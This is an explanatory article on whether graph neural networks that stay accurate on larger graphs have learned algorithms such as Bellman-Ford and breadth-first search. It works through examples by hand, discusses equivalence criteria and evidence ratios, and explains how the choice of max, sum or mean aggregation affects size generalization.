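# Does success on larger graphs show that a graph neural network has learned an algorithm?

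## What happens when a graph network is asked to run an algorithm on a larger graph?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that works on graphs, which are sets of points with connections between some of them. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each point and updates these vectors in rounds, computing each new vector from the point's old vector and its neighbours' vectors. Researchers train such networks to carry out textbook algorithms, such as those that find the shortest route between two places on a map. They usually train the networks on small graphs, often of about 20 points, and test them on graphs several times larger. If the answers stay correct, many readers take this as a sign that the network has learned the algorithm, because an algorithm works on inputs of every size.

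### Graphs and the message-passing update

A graph consists of nodes and edges. Each edge joins two nodes, which are called neighbours. An edge may have a number, called its edge weight, which can represent a length or a cost. The degree of a node is the number of its neighbours. The diameter of a graph is the largest number of edges on a shortest route between any two nodes, where "shortest" means having the fewest edges, regardless of their weights.

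In a message-passing network, each round has three parts. For every edge, a small neural network *M* computes a message from the vectors at the two ends and the edge weight. An aggregation (maximum, minimum, sum or mean, taken entry by entry) combines all messages that arrive at a node into one vector. A second small network *U* computes the node's new vector from its old one and this combined message. If $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node *v* after *t* rounds, $N(v)$ the set of its neighbours, $w_{uv}$ the weight of the edge between *u* and *v*, and $\bigoplus$ the aggregation, then

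$$h_v^{(t)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t-1)},\, h_u^{(t-1)},\, w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the numbers inside *M* and *U*, which are the network's parameters (also called weights, though they are unrelated to edge weights). All nodes share the same functions within a round (Jegelka, 2022, *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*), and the formula does not depend on the number of nodes. *M* always takes two vectors and an edge weight, and the aggregation returns one vector however many messages it receives. A network trained on 20-node graphs can therefore run on 20,000-node graphs with the same parameters, which an ordinary feedforward network with a fixed number of inputs cannot do. Whether the output is still right depends heavily on the aggregation, since a sum grows with the number of messages and a maximum need not.

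Most networks in this field have three parts. An encoder turns the problem's input into vectors, a processor updates those vectors through rounds of message passing, and a decoder turns the final vectors into an answer.

### Two algorithms, worked by hand

Breadth-first search, in its simplest use, finds all nodes that some chain of edges connects to a chosen source. Each node holds a single bit $x_v$, which is 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. In every round a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is 1, and a bit that is 1 stays 1:

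$$x_v^{(t)} = \max\Big(x_v^{(t-1)},\ \max_{u \in N(v)} x_u^{(t-1)}\Big).$$

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds the length of the shortest route from the source to every node, where the length of a route is the sum of its edge weights. Each node holds a distance $d_v$, which starts at 0 for the source and at infinity for all others, and the update is

$$d_v^{(t)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(t-1)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(t-1)} + w_{uv}\big)\Big).$$

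After *K* rounds, the value at a node is the length of the shortest path to it that uses at most *K* edges. The algorithm that stops there is called *K*-step Bellman-Ford.

The example graph has five nodes, S (the source), A, B, C and D, and five weighted edges: S–A (weight 1), S–B (5), A–B (2), B–C (1) and C–D (2). The table shows the Bellman-Ford distances after each round and, in the last column, the nodes that breadth-first search has reached.

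| Round | S | A | B | C | D | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | S |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | ∞ | ∞ | S, A, B |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | ∞ | S, A, B, C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | all |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | all |

In round 2, the candidate distances at B are its current 5, 0 + 5 from S, 1 + 2 from A, and infinity from C, so B takes the smallest, 3. C becomes 6 in the same round because it uses B's old distance of 5, and it gets the better value in round 3. D gets its better value one round after C, and a fifth round would change nothing.

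Breadth-first search finishes in three rounds because the diameter of the graph is 3. Bellman-Ford needs four because the lightest route from S to D, through A, B and C, has four edges. With *n* nodes and no negative weights, a lightest route never needs more than *n* − 1 edges, so *n* − 1 rounds are always enough.

Each row of the table is also the output of one network layer if *M* adds the edge weight to the neighbour's distance, the aggregation takes the minimum over the neighbours and the node itself, and *U* passes the result on unchanged. Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, note that *K* such layers represent *K*-step Bellman-Ford exactly. For breadth-first search, *M* passes on the neighbour's bit and the aggregation takes the maximum. Maximum aggregation can do Bellman-Ford too, since the smallest of several numbers is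 minus the largest of their negatives.

The networks need a finite number to represent infinity. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, use a number larger than the sum of all edge weights in the graph. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on both algorithms at once and used one more than the length of the longest of the graph's shortest routes.

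This shows only that suitable parameters exist. Training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce error on examples, and it may well produce different parameters.

### How far information travels

Each round carries information across one edge, so after *L* rounds a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most *L* edges away. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states this limit as a formal proposition. Under-reaching occurs when a network has too few layers to cover the distances that matter in a task. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes it as a limit of the architecture that can be removed completely by adding enough layers, but not by changing the parameters or increasing the width.

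If the small graph is extended by joining a node E to D and a node F to E, each by an edge of weight 1, a four-layer network gives wrong distances for both new nodes even if its layers perform the Bellman-Ford update perfectly. It returns 9 for E, the length of S–B–C–D–E, because that is the best route with at most four edges. The true distance is 7, over five edges. For F it returns the stand-in for infinity, although the true distance is 8. A network of fixed depth *L* can match at most *L* steps of an algorithm of this kind, so however well it is trained, it must fail on graphs where the shortest routes need more than *L* edges.

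Some tasks need no more rounds on a large graph than on a small one. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, work out two cases on a ring of *N* nodes, each holding an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first, every node must output the sum of all the numbers, divided by $\sqrt{N}$. After *k* rounds a node has access to 2*k* + 1 of them, and the smallest possible mean squared error is 1 − (2*k* + 1)/*N* as long as 2*k* + 1 is at most *N*. Four rounds are enough for an exact answer on a ring of 9, but on a ring of 100 the best error is 0.91, hardly better than the error of 1 from always answering zero. In the second case, each node repeatedly mixes its own fixed input with the average of its two neighbours' values, and the average has a share α below 1. Stopping after *k* rounds then leaves a mean squared error of at most α²ᵏ. With α = 0.5,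 four rounds leave an error below 0.004 on a ring of any size. Shortest paths resemble the sum more than the mixing, because a source's influence does not shrink with distance.

Depth affects how much information a network can carry as well as how far, so a network with enough layers for information to reach its destination may still be unable to carry all of it. Loukas (2019), in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, proved that message-passing networks cannot solve several graph problems unless depth times width (the length of the vectors) exceeds a polynomial of the graph size.

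The number of nodes and the number of steps therefore need separate attention in any result on large graphs. Wittig and colleagues tested on graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes and found that error did not rise with size. But their networks had two or three layers and the target was two or three steps of Bellman-Ford, so the number of steps did not increase with graph size.

### Repeating a layer, and knowing when to stop

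A recurrent graph neural network uses the same parameters in every round, so it can run for more rounds than it did in training. This removes the fixed limit on how far information can travel through the graph, but it does not guarantee correct answers. Wang and colleagues treat reach and accuracy as separate requirements. A layer that predicts well at the training depth may still approximate the algorithm's update poorly on the vectors that appear in later rounds, and small errors can accumulate from one round to the next.

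Such a network also needs a rule for stopping. Bellman-Ford never needs more than *n* − 1 rounds, but the plain message-passing update never gives a node the value of *n*. Bollen, Van den Bussche and colleagues (2025), in *Halting Recurrent GNNs and the Graded μ-Calculus*, name this as the main difficulty in guaranteeing that a recurrent network halts with the right result. A node also cannot stop just because its value has stayed the same for a round. In the table, D stays at infinity for two rounds before a finite distance reaches it.

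Researchers have used several methods to decide when a run should stop. In the construction by Bollen and colleagues, a halting function outputs yes or no at each node after every round, and the run ends in the first round in which every node's output is yes. Bonet (2026), in *Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Set-Based Aggregation*, uses no stop signal and takes the values to which the vectors converge as the network's output, so the vectors must converge. In their 2019 experiments, Veličković and colleagues used a learned stop signal, computed from the node vectors and their average over the whole graph, and limited the number of rounds to the number of nodes. On 100-node graphs, five times the training size, the learned signal matched the real algorithm at 97.82% of steps.

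A simpler solution is to set the number of rounds from outside the network. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of 30 textbook algorithms that became a common test bed. In its baseline experiments, the network ran at test time for as many steps as the recorded run of the true algorithm. A good score in this setup is not evidence that the network can determine when it has finished.

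### Hints

Besides their length, the benchmark's recorded runs contain hints, which are training labels for the intermediate states of an algorithm. For the five-node graph, the final answer is the last row of the table and the hints are the rows above it. At every step the decoder predicts the current hint, training penalises the difference from the true one, and the prediction can go back into the processor as input for the next step. During training, Veličković and colleagues fed back the true hint half the time, to keep early mistakes from spoiling the rest of the run. At test time, they fed back only the network's own predictions.

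Hints, which are labels for an algorithm's intermediate states, push a network towards one particular procedure. All sorting algorithms give the same output for the same list, so only their intermediate states distinguish them. In the 2019 experiments, hints also helped with larger graphs. The network had to identify the node before each node on the shortest route from the source. After training on 20-node graphs, the best network, which used maximum aggregation, got 88.79% of these right on 100-node graphs with hints and 78.84% without them. This advantage has not proved general. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) reports results without hints that were competitive with the best hint-based results at the time, and *SALSA-CLRS* (2023), a larger-scale successor to the benchmark, notes that leaving hints out may even help.

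### Larger graphs and different graphs

Size generalization means keeping accuracy on graphs with more nodes than any training graph. Veličković and colleagues compared the 2019 design to a programmer who inspects a few small cases by hand and writes a procedure that should work on all of them. Their best network, again trained on 20-node graphs, predicted the preceding node correctly 96.84% of the time at 20 nodes and 67.66% at 1,500. It was far more accurate than its competitors at the sizes where the researchers compared them, but an exact Bellman-Ford implementation would not lose accuracy on larger graphs.

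A structural shift is a change between training and test graphs in degrees, path lengths or graph family, with or without a change in size. Structure and size often change together. In an Erdős-Rényi random graph, each pair of nodes is joined independently with probability *p*, so the average degree is about *p*(*n* − 1). With *p* = 0.5, it rises from 7.5 at 16 nodes to 31.5 at 64, so the test changes the number of messages per node as well as the number of nodes. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) separates the two effects by using regular graphs, in which every node has the same degree. One set of tests raises only the number of nodes, another changes only the degree, and a third changes both. For some algorithms, networks had difficulty with the change in degree even when the number of nodes stayed the same.

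Erdős-Rényi graphs usually have short routes even when they are large, which limits what a test on them can show. Other common test families differ from them mainly in how far apart their nodes lie. A path is a single line of nodes, so a path of 100 nodes has diameter 99. A square grid of 100 nodes has diameter 18 and no degree above 4. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so there is exactly one route between any two nodes that uses no edge twice, and finding the shortest route involves no choice. A tree's diameter can be as small as 2, when all other nodes are attached to one central node, or as large as that of a path.

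*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) observes that work on learned algorithms typically measures success by generalization beyond the training data, often to larger inputs. This test is plausible because a network that has only memorised the statistics of 16-node graphs should fail on 64-node graphs. But correct distances don't show which procedure the network followed, since different procedures can produce the same distances. On the five-node graph, Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm both end with 0, 1, 3, 4 and 6. Bellman-Ford temporarily assigns 6 to C and 8 to D, while Dijkstra's algorithm, which settles nodes one at a time in order of distance, never assigns those values. A trained network might follow either algorithm, or some other rule that happens to work on the test graphs.

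## What would count as having learned the algorithm, and how strong is the inference from correct outputs?

A network that returns the right distances on large graphs could have learned Bellman-Ford in three senses, each stronger than the one before.

- Same outputs: on every graph, the network's final answers equal those of the algorithm.
- Same steps: the network's intermediate states also correspond to the algorithm's, round by round. On the five-node graph, the vectors after round 2 would have to encode the distances 0, 1, 3, 6 and infinity.
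- Same computation: the operations that lead from one state to the next are also the algorithm's. For Bellman-Ford, the network would have to add each edge weight to the neighbour's distance and keep the smallest result.

The distinction comes from cognitive science, where a program written to model human thinking may give the same answers as a person without working the same way. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Computation and Cognition*, calls two processes weakly equivalent if they have the same input-output behaviour, which is the same-outputs sense, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, makes strong equivalence precise by requiring that each intermediate state of one procedure have exactly one counterpart in the other and that the transitions between states match. This condition is close to the same-steps sense.

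Not everyone thinks the procedure matters when the outputs are the same. Buller discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that takes a number *n* and returns (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*. Its programmer then reveals that the last part is really + (2*n* − *n*). Flanagan would accept both formulas as explanations of the machine because they predict the same outputs. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the machine passes through, so at most one is true. Flanagan's view is enough for someone who only wants correct distances, but "the network has learned Bellman-Ford" is a claim about the procedure.

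Two programs can produce the same intermediate results by different operations. A program could produce the same rows as Bellman-Ford by computing each row *t* from scratch, listing all routes with at most *t* edges and picking the shortest to each node, but the amount of work would be very different. In a chain of 20 triangles, each sharing a corner with the next, more than a million routes lead from one end to the other without visiting a node twice, while Bellman-Ford needs 120 additions per round. By Pylyshyn's test, two processes run the same algorithm only if their number of steps depends on the input in the same way, although the absolute number may differ between machines. He regards this condition as necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

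Comparing steps also requires a translation, because a network's vectors do not contain the table itself. A network that stores −*d* or 2*d* + 3 in place of the distance *d* should still count as running Bellman-Ford. But the translation has to be simple, because a decoder powerful enough to solve shortest paths by itself could produce the right table from vectors that merely describe the graph. In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) found a similar problem in graph attention networks, where each node takes a weighted average of its neighbours' messages and the network computes the averaging weights itself. In the standard design, edge weights influenced only the averaging weights and the decoder, so it was unclear where a network trained on Bellman-Ford added up its distances. They suspected that the decoder did part of the work.

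### Different steps to the same distances

Dijkstra's algorithm starts from the same values as Bellman-Ford but settles the nodes one at a time, nearest first. Settling a node makes its distance final and updates only its neighbours. The table shows both algorithms' runs on the five-node graph side by side, with the distances in the order S, A, B, C, D.

| Step | Dijkstra settles | Dijkstra's distances | Bellman-Ford's distances |
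|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0, 1, 5, ∞, ∞ | 0, 1, 5, ∞, ∞ |
| 2 | A | 0, 1, 3, ∞, ∞ | 0, 1, 3, 6, ∞ |
| 3 | B | 0, 1, 3, 4, ∞ | 0, 1, 3, 4, 8 |
| 4 | C | 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 |

A fifth step settles D and changes nothing. The two algorithms agree on 18 of the 20 entries, so a network that ran Dijkstra's algorithm perfectly would score 90% on a test of whether its intermediate states match Bellman-Ford's. An average over all entries can hide the few where two algorithms differ.

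The difference between Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm is clearer on other graphs. If 100 nodes each connect only to the source, Bellman-Ford finishes in one round, while Dijkstra's algorithm still settles the nodes one at a time. On a line of 101 nodes with the source at one end, both need about 100 steps. Their step counts therefore depend on the graph's shape in different ways, which makes them different algorithms by Pylyshyn's criterion.

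Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm are guaranteed to return the same distances only if no edge weight is negative. For example, suppose a graph has three one-way edges: S to A with weight 2, S to B with weight 3, and B to A with weight −2. Bellman-Ford returns the correct distance of 1 from S to A. Dijkstra's algorithm settles A at 2 before it gets to B, and never corrects it. So whether two procedures have the same outputs depends on the set of inputs, and a test set with only positive weights cannot distinguish these two, however large the graphs are.

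A trained network may also use a procedure found in no textbook. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers (the type of network behind language models) to find shortest paths in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. The networks reached 99.42% accuracy on new graphs of the same sizes but showed no sign of using Dijkstra's or Bellman's method. Instead, they appeared to give each edge a position in a space derived from the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph, and to move along the edges closest to the target. A separate program that follows this procedure scored 99.32%.

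Saldyt and Kambhampati looked for the same gap in graph networks. They built reference networks that ran the algorithms exactly, setting the parameters directly instead of training them. They compared trained networks with the algorithms on final answers, intermediate states and averaging weights. Networks trained on breadth-first search averaged 94.82% accuracy on larger graphs, and the best reached 99.71%. But they predicted the intermediate states well only in the first few steps, and their averaging weights resembled those of the reference only slightly, and only early in the run. Across trained networks, accuracy was not strongly related to either measure of similarity.

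This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the networks learned a different algorithm. Saldyt and Kambhampati point out that the networks may track which nodes they have reached but fail to decode this into the right predictions. The reference network is also one of many ways to carry out breadth-first search, so different averaging weights need not mean a different procedure. But the results show that a high score on larger graphs is a poor guide to whether the intermediate states match.

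### The argument from larger graphs

The usual inference from size generalization to the algorithm has three premises:

1. A rule that memorises the training graphs, or that works only at their size, would fail on larger graphs.
2. The network does not fail on larger graphs.
3. Of the explanations that remain, the algorithm is the best.

There is a good case for it, because many accidental rules fail on larger graphs. Depth-first search, which follows one chain of edges as far as it can before backing up and trying another, provides a clear example. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks scored about 99% on it at the training sizes but averaged 11.82% on larger graphs. What they had learned depended on size, and more tests at the training sizes would not have revealed this.

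Success on larger graphs is also hard to dismiss as a product of fitting. Pylyshyn (1980), in *Computation and cognition*, warns against models that researchers can adjust after the fact to match whatever they have observed. A network trained on graphs of at most 20 nodes gets no feedback on its answers for 100 nodes, so its parameters were never adjusted to make those answers right. This point is weaker if researchers train many networks and report the one that does best on large graphs. The Bellman-Ford update is also a single short rule for all nodes and all sizes. It would be quite a coincidence if a collection of special rules agreed with it at sizes that played no part in training, so the short general rule is the simpler explanation.

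The weakest point in this argument is the assumption that a false rule becomes less accurate as graphs grow, because some become more accurate. Suppose a network must return the number of edges on the shortest route from the source to each node, and it answers 0 for the source, 1 for each of its neighbours and 2 for every other node. In an Erdős-Rényi graph with *p* = 0.5, a node that is not a neighbour of the source is at distance 2 if the two share a neighbour, which happens with probability 1 − 0.75ⁿ⁻². That probability is 98.2% at 16 nodes, and at 64 nodes the rule is wrong for fewer than one such node in 50 million. The rule involves no search, yet it would score higher on larger graphs of this kind than on the training data. On a line of 64 nodes with the source at one end, it is right only for the source and the two nodes closest to it.

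A rule can also give correct outputs on graphs of every size without being the intended algorithm. For example, *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) found that one network derived reachability from its own distance estimates.

It is often only roughly true that the network "does not fail". Saldyt and Kambhampati's Bellman-Ford networks averaged 86.59% on the larger graphs, and the best got 92.24%. They take any shortfall from 100% as a sign that the network has missed some part of the algorithm. This is a little too strict, since a network with the right operations but slightly inaccurate parameters would also make mistakes. The score also depends on whether it measures node accuracy, the share of nodes with a correct answer, or graph accuracy, the share of graphs on which every node is correct. If errors were independent, 99% node accuracy would mean only about 53% graph accuracy at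 64 nodes.

Even a perfect score leaves infinitely many graphs unchecked. If a network makes no mistakes on 1,000 randomly drawn graphs, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of graphs drawn in the same way. This figure does not apply to larger graphs or other families of graphs. Flanagan's machine adds to its input a product that is zero for the inputs 1 to 5, so it returns each of those numbers unchanged. A tester who stopped there would expect 6 to return 6, but the machine returns 126.

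Networks can have such breaking points too. One that performs the Bellman-Ford update exactly, but uses 1,000 to stand for infinity, is correct as long as all distances stay below 1,000. A node whose true distance is 1,200 keeps its starting value. No test on graphs with shorter routes would reveal this, and only a mathematical proof can cover every size. It would still be odd to say that such a network had not learned Bellman-Ford, since ordinary programs also fail on numbers too large for the machine. A network with a limit like this can differ from the algorithm in its outputs on some graphs and still match its steps and operations wherever the limit does not apply.

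That infinitely many alternatives exist isn't a decisive objection by itself. Pylyshyn notes that in any science, a finite set of observations fits an unlimited number of models, including some in which the earth is flat. Scientists don't treat these as serious competitors, because such models would need a new repair for each new observation. Anyone who objects to the inference from large graphs therefore has to name a rival rule that a network might plausibly learn. One such rule answers 2 for every non-neighbour, and it is simpler than breadth-first search.

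Simplicity is a less reliable guide here than it is in physics. Buller describes a 1966 memory experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then had to say whether a given digit had been on it. The efficient method is to go through the list and stop at a match. Reaction times rose with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position, which suggests that people searched the whole list each time. Buller concludes that one should not rule out inefficient procedures in advance.

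Experiments with trained networks give a similar reason for caution. Saldyt and Kambhampati showed that about 500 parameters are enough to run Bellman-Ford or breadth-first search exactly. They then trained networks of this size from 1,024 random starting points. The best accuracy on Bellman-Ford was 88.77%, even with an architecture modified to suit the algorithm, so training did not find an exact solution. An algorithm that is simple to program may be hard to reach by small changes to random parameters.

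### How far a passed test should move belief

How much a test supports the algorithm depends on how likely a rival rule is to pass it. Buller makes the same point about evidence in general: data are relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour at least one theory over another. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It is the probability of the result if the network runs the algorithm, divided by the probability of the same result if it follows the rival. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

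$$\frac{P(\text{algorithm}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{rival}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{algorithm})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{rival})}\times\frac{P(\text{algorithm})}{P(\text{rival})}$$

Suppose a network running the algorithm passes a test 99% of the time (not always, because trained parameters are inexact), and a network following the rival passes 90% of the time. The ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, so someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should raise the algorithm's probability from 50% to only 52% after a pass. If the rival passes only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.99/0.05 = 19.8, and the same person should move from 50% to 95%. The two tests can differ this much as evidence even if both use large graphs and the network scores the same on both.

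In both cases, a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Failure on the easy test has a probability of 1% if the network has learned the algorithm and 10% under the rival explanation, so it shifts the odds tenfold towards the rival. Failure on the hard test shifts them 95-fold.

Testing on more graphs of the same kind adds less evidence than independent tests would. The likelihood ratios from ten independent easy tests would multiply to about 2.6. But a rule suited to Erdős-Rényi graphs works on nearly all of them, so a network that follows it and has passed on the first hundred will almost certainly pass on the next thousand. Testing on a single line of nodes is far more informative, because the rule that answers 2 for every non-neighbour is certain to fail there.

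The calculation also depends on considering the right rival rules. Suppose a network that does not run the algorithm has a 90% chance of following the rule that passes the hard test 5% of the time, and a 10% chance of following another rule that passes 90% of the time. The overall chance of a pass without the algorithm is then 13.5%, and the ratio is 7.3, rather than the 19.8 we get by overlooking the second rule.

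Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm give the same final distances when weights are positive and both run without error. A test on final distances therefore has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between them, and accuracy on a million nodes would not show which of the two a network follows. Pylyshyn faced the same difficulty in psychology, where critics argued that behaviour alone could never reveal the algorithm. He answered that different kinds of behaviour can serve as different kinds of evidence. Psychologists use reaction time, for example, as an indirect measure of how much processing a task requires, rather than as one more output for a model to reproduce.

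The nearest equivalent for a graph network is to stop it after each round and read off its answer. On the five-node graph, the two algorithms already differ at node C after two rounds. Buller argues that such evidence can decide between theories of the mind only if types of computational state correspond regularly to types of brain state. Comparing a network with an algorithm similarly assumes that one round of the network corresponds to one step of the algorithm. A network that spent two rounds on every Bellman-Ford update would be running the same algorithm at half the speed, but its answers would differ from the table in every round until it had nearly finished.

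## Why do maximum and sum behave so differently as graphs grow?

A node may have 5 neighbours in a small training graph and 100 in a large test graph. Aggregation is the only part of the update that receives more messages in the larger graph. Maximum, sum and mean respond very differently to the extra messages.

### One signal among many small errors

Suppose a network has learned breadth-first search almost perfectly. Each node receives the message 1 from every neighbour that the search has reached. Every other neighbour should send 0 but sends 0.02, an error too small for training to remove. The node aggregates these messages and compares the result with a threshold to decide whether the search has reached any of its neighbours. If all nodes in training have degree 5, a natural threshold is halfway between the aggregated value for one reached neighbour and the value for none.

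| Aggregation | Degree 5, one reached | Degree 5, none | Threshold | Degree 100, one reached | Degree 100, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 2.98 | 2.00 |
| Mean | 0.216 | 0.02 | 0.118 | 0.0298 | 0.02 |

With the maximum, the values at degree 100 are the same as at degree 5, so the threshold still works. With the sum, the 100 leaks at degree 100 add up to 2.00, far above the threshold, so the output is "reached" although no neighbour is. This error begins at degree 30. With the mean, the one real signal shrinks to 0.0298 at degree 100, far below the threshold, so the output is "not reached" although one neighbour is. This error begins at degree 11.

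More accurate messages would fix the sum's errors but not the mean's. Without any leak, the sum is at least 1 if the search has reached a neighbour and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.5 is right at every degree. If the search has reached only one of a node's *d* neighbours, the mean is 1/*d*, which shrinks as the degree grows. A threshold of 0.1, again halfway between the two possible values at degree 5 (0 and 0.2), still misses a single reached neighbour at nodes of degree 11 or more.

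A sum network could also learn to correct for its leak. If every neighbour sends a second message that is always 1, these messages add up to the node's degree, and subtracting 0.02 times the degree from the original sum leaves 0.98 or 0. But training on nodes of degree 5 doesn't favour this correction, since a fixed threshold works just as well there.

The maximum can also fail, because of rare large errors. Suppose one in 1,000 messages from unreached neighbours is 0.6, above the threshold of 0.51. A node with 5 unreached neighbours is then wrongly marked as reached 0.5% of the time, and a node with 100 is wrongly marked 9.5% of the time.

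Errors in a sum can also multiply from round to round. Suppose all nodes hold the same number and should keep it. Suppose also that a network trained on graphs where every node has degree 5 has learned to multiply each message by 1/5 before summing. At degree 100, the result is 20 times too large after one round and 160,000 times too large after four. A mean or a maximum would return the right number at any degree.

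### The 2019 comparison

Veličković and colleagues compared the three aggregations in their 2019 experiments. They expected the maximum to do best, because many graph algorithms have to choose among neighbours, for example to find the one on the shortest route. They used seven families of graphs:

- ladders
- grids
- trees
- Erdős-Rényi graphs
- Barabási-Albert graphs, which grow by attaching each new node to four or five existing ones
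- community graphs, with four dense groups and few edges between them
- caveman graphs, with four thinned-out clusters and a few shortcuts

For each family they generated 100 training graphs of 20 nodes, and five test graphs at each of 20, 50 and 100 nodes.

As graphs grow from 20 to 100 nodes, their degrees change by very different amounts across the families. In a grid, no node has more than four neighbours at any size. In the community graphs, each pair of nodes in the same group is joined with probability 0.7, so the average degree rises from about 3 to about 17.5.

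The table gives the accuracy of the final answers on reachability and on the preceding node of the shortest route.

| Aggregation | Reachability, 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes | Preceding node, 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.80% | 96.84% | 93.88% | 88.79% |
| Sum | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.63% | 80.49% | 52.06% | 37.32% |
| Mean | 100.0% | 57.89% | 21.40% | 93.20% | 58.02% | 43.93% |

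On reachability, the sum's final answers are nearly as accurate as the maximum's, but final accuracy doesn't penalize false positives, because every node in a connected graph should end up marked "reached". The sum's average accuracy over all steps was lower, at 94.72%. The mean's errors must mostly have been reached nodes that it marked as unreached. Both results fit the leakage example, where a sum gives false positives and a mean misses real signals.

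The researchers attribute the results partly to training one network on two algorithms. They report that breadth-first search on its own is fully learnable with every aggregation they tried, and that the differences appeared when a network learned it together with Bellman-Ford. In that setting, they say, the sum's messages exploded on larger graphs, while the mean network used most of its capacity for shortest paths. The table therefore doesn't isolate the effects of leakage and dilution.

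As the paper describes them, *M* and *U* were linear maps, so the maximum was the only nonlinear operation within a round, and the sum and mean networks had none. This may be one reason the sum was already 16 points behind the maximum at the training size.

The maximum, mean and sum differed even more in their estimated distances than in their final answers. At 20 nodes, the mean squared error was 0.005 for the maximum, 0.021 for the mean and 0.156 for the sum. At 100 nodes, it was 0.238 for the maximum and 91.58 for the mean, and the paper lists it as infinite for the sum. An error of 91.58 means distances were typically off by more than 9, in graphs where no edge was longer than 1.

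Accuracy at the training size was a poor guide to which aggregation would work best on larger graphs. The researchers also trained networks on Prim's algorithm, which connects all nodes with the smallest total edge weight by adding one node at a time. At 20 nodes, the mean network picked the right next node 90.56% of the time and the maximum network 87.85%. At 100 nodes, the mean network's accuracy fell to 20.63% and the maximum network's to 41.37%.

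Some of the maximum's success on shortest paths came from its training. Leaving out the hints lowered its accuracy in predicting the preceding node by about 10 points at 100 nodes, but by only about 1 point at 20. Without the reachability task, accuracy was only 78.29% at 20 nodes and 81.06% at 100, so the second task helped even at the training size. Learning breadth-first search first and Bellman-Ford afterwards gave 83.16% at 100 nodes, less than learning both together. But all these variants were far more accurate than the sum and the mean, which had both the hints and the second task, so the choice of aggregation mattered more than either.

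The best maximum network identified the preceding node with 76.46% accuracy on graphs of 500 nodes and 72.74% on graphs of 1,000. Another maximum network, trained on graphs of 100 nodes, got 96.25% at 1,000. Accuracy therefore fell less with a tenfold increase from 100 nodes than with a fivefold increase from 20, so the loss depends on the training graphs as well as on how much larger the test graphs are.

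### Getting a minimum out of a sum

Shortest paths are harder to compute with a sum than reachability is, because Bellman-Ford needs the smallest candidate distance and a sum combines all of them. A sum can still approximate the smallest distance if each neighbour sends $e^{-d}$ instead of its candidate distance *d*. Short distances then produce large messages, and minus the natural logarithm of the sum is close to the smallest distance. For the candidates 3, 5 and 5, this gives 2.76, when the right answer is 3. For one candidate of 3 and 99 candidates of 5, the right answer is still 3, but the result is 0.33.

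A steeper function works better. If neighbours send $e^{-10d}$ and the node divides the logarithm by 10, both results are almost exactly 3. But a hundred candidates all equal to 3 then give 2.54, so the error still depends on the node's degree.

A trained network would have to learn such curved functions from examples. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that with minimum aggregation, *M* only has to learn to add an edge weight to a distance. With a sum, the learned parts have to perform the nonlinear step, and networks of this kind rarely extrapolate nonlinear functions correctly. In their shortest-path experiments, building in the minimum helped much more on data beyond the training range than on data like the training data.

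### One network for all sizes

The sum networks discussed so far failed because of the parameters they learned in training. Rosenbluth, Toenshoff and Grohe (2023) proved in *Some Might Say All You Need Is Sum* that some failures would remain even with ideal parameters. Their results concern uniform expressivity. A function is uniformly expressible if, for any chosen accuracy, a single network achieves that accuracy on graphs of all sizes. The network cannot grow with the graph, as *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?* (2024) stresses. Non-uniform expressivity is a weaker requirement that allows a different and possibly much larger network for each number of nodes.

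The sum is the most powerful of the three by the non-uniform standard. If two neighbours each hold 1, the sum is 2, and if three do, it is 3, while the maximum and the mean are 1 in both cases. *Logical Characterizations of GNNs with Mean Aggregation* (2025) ranks sum above mean and mean above maximum for graphs of a fixed size, but finds more varied results when one network must work at all sizes. According to Rosenbluth and colleagues, many people overlook this difference and so believe that sum networks can do everything the others can.

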